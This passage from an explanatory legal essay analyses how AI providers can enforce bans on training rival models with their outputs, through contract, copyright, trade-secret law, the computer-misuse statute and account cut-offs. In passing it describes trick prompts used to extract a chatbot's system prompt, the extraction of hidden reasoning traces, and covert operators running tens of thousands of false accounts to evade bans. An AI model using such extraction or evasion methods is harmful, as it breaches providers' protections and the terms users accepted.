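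A court order to stop selling the competing model would help a provider more than capped damages. Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to private arbitration but keep the right to ask a court for such orders. An order could be a serious threat to an American company but is less of one to a company in China, and it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

A provider that can prove copying could still lose its contract claim, because US federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, suspected Google of copying its transcriptions. It had marked them by alternating straight and curly apostrophes in a pattern that spelled "red-handed" in Morse code, and it found the pattern in Google's search results. A federal appeals court nevertheless ruled in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) that the contract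 claim was really a copyright claim, which Genius couldn't bring because it didn't own the lyrics.

Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a different appeals court enforced a licence on a telephone database that copyright probably didn't protect, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who accept it. A federal judge in California came closer to the Genius view in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a case about scraping posts from X. The California ruling matters because Anthropic's and OpenAI's American contracts send court cases to that state.

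A ban on using a model for engineering help should survive this objection more easily than a ban on training on its answers. The Genius rule concerns contracts that control the copying of text. A coding agent that debugs a training run is providing a service, and a court could enforce a limit on that service without creating a private form of copyright.

AI companies may also want to avoid a test case because a ruling that enforced their bans on training would give publishers a precedent to use against them. The companies trained their own models on web pages, and the terms of many websites forbid copying for that purpose.

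### Copyright in a model's answers

Copyright would be a stronger tool than contract, since it binds everyone and can lead to large damages. But American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The US Copyright Office concluded that year that writing a prompt isn't normally enough to make someone the author of the result. If a person edits a program that Claude wrote, copyright may protect their contribution, but the rights belong to them or their employer, not to Anthropic.

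Irish law, which governs the Anthropic and OpenAI contracts with customers in the European Economic Area, protects some computer-generated works. The author is whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work, which could be the customer. Even if the author is the provider, both providers give customers any rights they have in the output.

Anthropic transfers its rights in outputs "subject to Customer's compliance" with the terms, so it could argue that a customer who trains a rival model never received those rights. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has no such condition. The argument helps Anthropic only if it had rights in the outputs to begin with, which it usually doesn't in the United States.

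Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal search engine partly on material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Ross had bought the material from another company that had access to Westlaw, so it was in much the same position as the laboratory that buys conversations. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in many of the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write, and rejected its defence of fair use. Ross appealed. Thomson Reuters could make this claim without a contract with Ross because people had written the summaries, but a provider can't make it about text that its model wrote.

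### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. American law forbids obtaining one by improper means, including misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering. A model's ordinary answer is unlikely to qualify as the provider's trade secret, because the provider sells such answers to anyone who asks. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI weaken any such claim further, because their contracts classify a customer's outputs as the *customer's* confidential information.

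The better argument, which underlies Wildeford and Bearman's proposed sanctions, is that millions of answers together can be a secret even if no single answer is. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is a precedent of sorts. A company had used a program to collect a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court said that even if each quote was public, taking enough of them to make up a large part of the secret database could be improper.

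The comparison is inexact because Compulife's quotes came straight out of its database, and enough of them would reproduce it, whereas a student model only learns to behave somewhat like its teacher. A court would have to decide that the behaviour itself is the secret, even though the provider shows it to every customer.

Hidden reasoning traces fit the law much better, because providers encrypt them and spend money to prevent their extraction. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also forbids customers from bypassing its protective measures, so a customer who extracts traces breaks the contract whether or not they build a competing model. If the companies' accounts are accurate, the campaign OpenAI stopped in July 2026 would be a stronger case than most of the earlier collection of answers.

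OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, sued its rival Pathway Medical in February 2025 over a related kind of extraction. It alleged that Pathway had used trick prompts to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. The complaint included claims for trade secret violations, computer misuse and breach of the terms of use. People had written the system prompt and OpenEvidence had kept it private, so even a win would do little to show whether similar claims could cover a model's ordinary answers.

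### Computer-misuse law

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. For a while, it seemed that breaking a website's terms might violate the law. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money. He had misused the database, but he hadn't broken this law because he was entitled to log in and view that record.

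A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers is in a similar position to that officer. The customer was allowed to send the prompts and receive the text, and the contract governs how the text is used afterwards.

A provider may have a stronger legal case once it has banned someone. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. An operator who opens hundreds of new accounts after an explicit ban is in a similar position. The provider still has to show that the same operator came back. This is much easier if it first sent a warning to a named company than if it only disabled 20,000 anonymous accounts, because the operator could then more easily dispute who knew about the ban.

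This law is also of little use to a provider whose main complaint is a competing model. Civil claims depend on harm connected with the intrusion, such as the cost of investigating it, which is different from sales lost to the student model. The Supreme Court read the required harm narrowly in *Van Buren*.

### Can a seller forbid its customers to compete?

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be harder to enforce in court than terms against harmful uses. Courts have long distrusted contracts that stop people from competing, and in copyright cases they sometimes refuse to enforce the copyright of an owner who uses a licence that way. This policy is reasonable because a company that sells a general-purpose tool to the whole economy could otherwise use its contracts to protect itself from every future rival.

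California is known for refusing to enforce agreements that keep workers from joining competitors, but it treats restrictions in contracts between businesses more leniently. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court said that judges should weigh whether such a restriction helps or harms competition overall.

Under that test, a provider could fairly answer that it only forbids customers from using its service to build a competing model. They can still build one by hiring engineers, using open-weight models, or training on DeepSeek-R1's output, which DeepSeek permits. A provider that invested heavily in its model might also sell less access, or charge more, if every buyer could use the model to make a replacement.

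That answer is stronger for training on a model's outputs than for engineering help. Coding agents are becoming ordinary software development tools. If all the best ones come with the same ban, a new AI company has to work with worse tools than companies in any other industry. American antitrust law would treat an agreement among providers to impose these clauses much more severely, but similar clauses don't prove that there was an agreement. Without one, a challenger would probably have to show that a single provider has enough market power to harm competition on its own. That is hard while four providers and several makers of open-weight models compete for customers.

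Anthropic's wording is the hardest to defend because it covers competing products of every kind. As Anthropic sells more finished software, more of its customers become competitors without changing what they do. A ban limited to general-purpose models would be easier to defend.

### Cutting customers off

Providers can enforce the ban without going to court. Anthropic can suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" the customer is breaking the ban, and accepts no liability for the consequences. Its standard terms also let it end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. SpaceXSI can block particular outputs without warning, but normally gives customers at least two business days to fix a problem before suspending them. Google Cloud's 2024 terms allowed immediate suspension on suspicion alone.

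Anthropic cut Windsurf's direct access to Claude models in June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy the coding company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut nearly all of this access with less than five days' notice, and that Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners.

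Neither explanation involved Windsurf breaking a rule. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf, and its users got Claude back. This suggests that Windsurf lost access because OpenAI planned to buy it, and that the chip shortage was at most part of the reason.

Anthropic did allege a breach when it cut off OpenAI itself about two months later. An Anthropic spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of the terms. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard industry practice, and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

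The two accounts describe different activities. Writing code for a new model with Claude's help falls under Anthropic's clause. Comparing models isn't building one, although a developer can use the results to decide what to improve. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests, which suggests that it objected to the coding. It published no records, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI used Claude for that work.

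The ban can also affect a competitor's staff when they use the model through another company's product. In January 2026, xAI employees found that Claude had stopped working for them in Cursor. Tony Wu, one of xAI's founders, told colleagues that Cursor had said the cause was a new Anthropic policy for major competitors. Wu expected losing Claude to slow xAI down, but also to push it to build its own coding product.

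Later that year, OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor, which one of Musk's companies had just bought. It gave the record of Musk's companies as its reason. As with Windsurf, the provider didn't need to prove that the customer had copied anything. This makes cut-offs quick and flexible, but also easy to use against a company only because of the buyer it chose.

The threat deters companies like these because they are identifiable and have contracts and products that depend on the model. A hypothetical software company with sales of $600 million a year would lose $50 million if being cut off halved its sales for the two months it took to switch providers. A 10% chance of this is an expected loss of $5 million, not counting customers who never return. Such a company has good reason to consult a lawyer before training on the provider's answers.

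An operator that copies a model in secret has much less to lose. Suppose it runs 25,000 false accounts, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's affiliates, and each costs $20 to replace. If the provider bans every one, the operator loses $500,000. It has no product that would stop working and no public relationship to protect, and it may already have saved the model's answers. The contract adds almost nothing to that risk, because an operator that has lied about its identity has already decided to break the contract.
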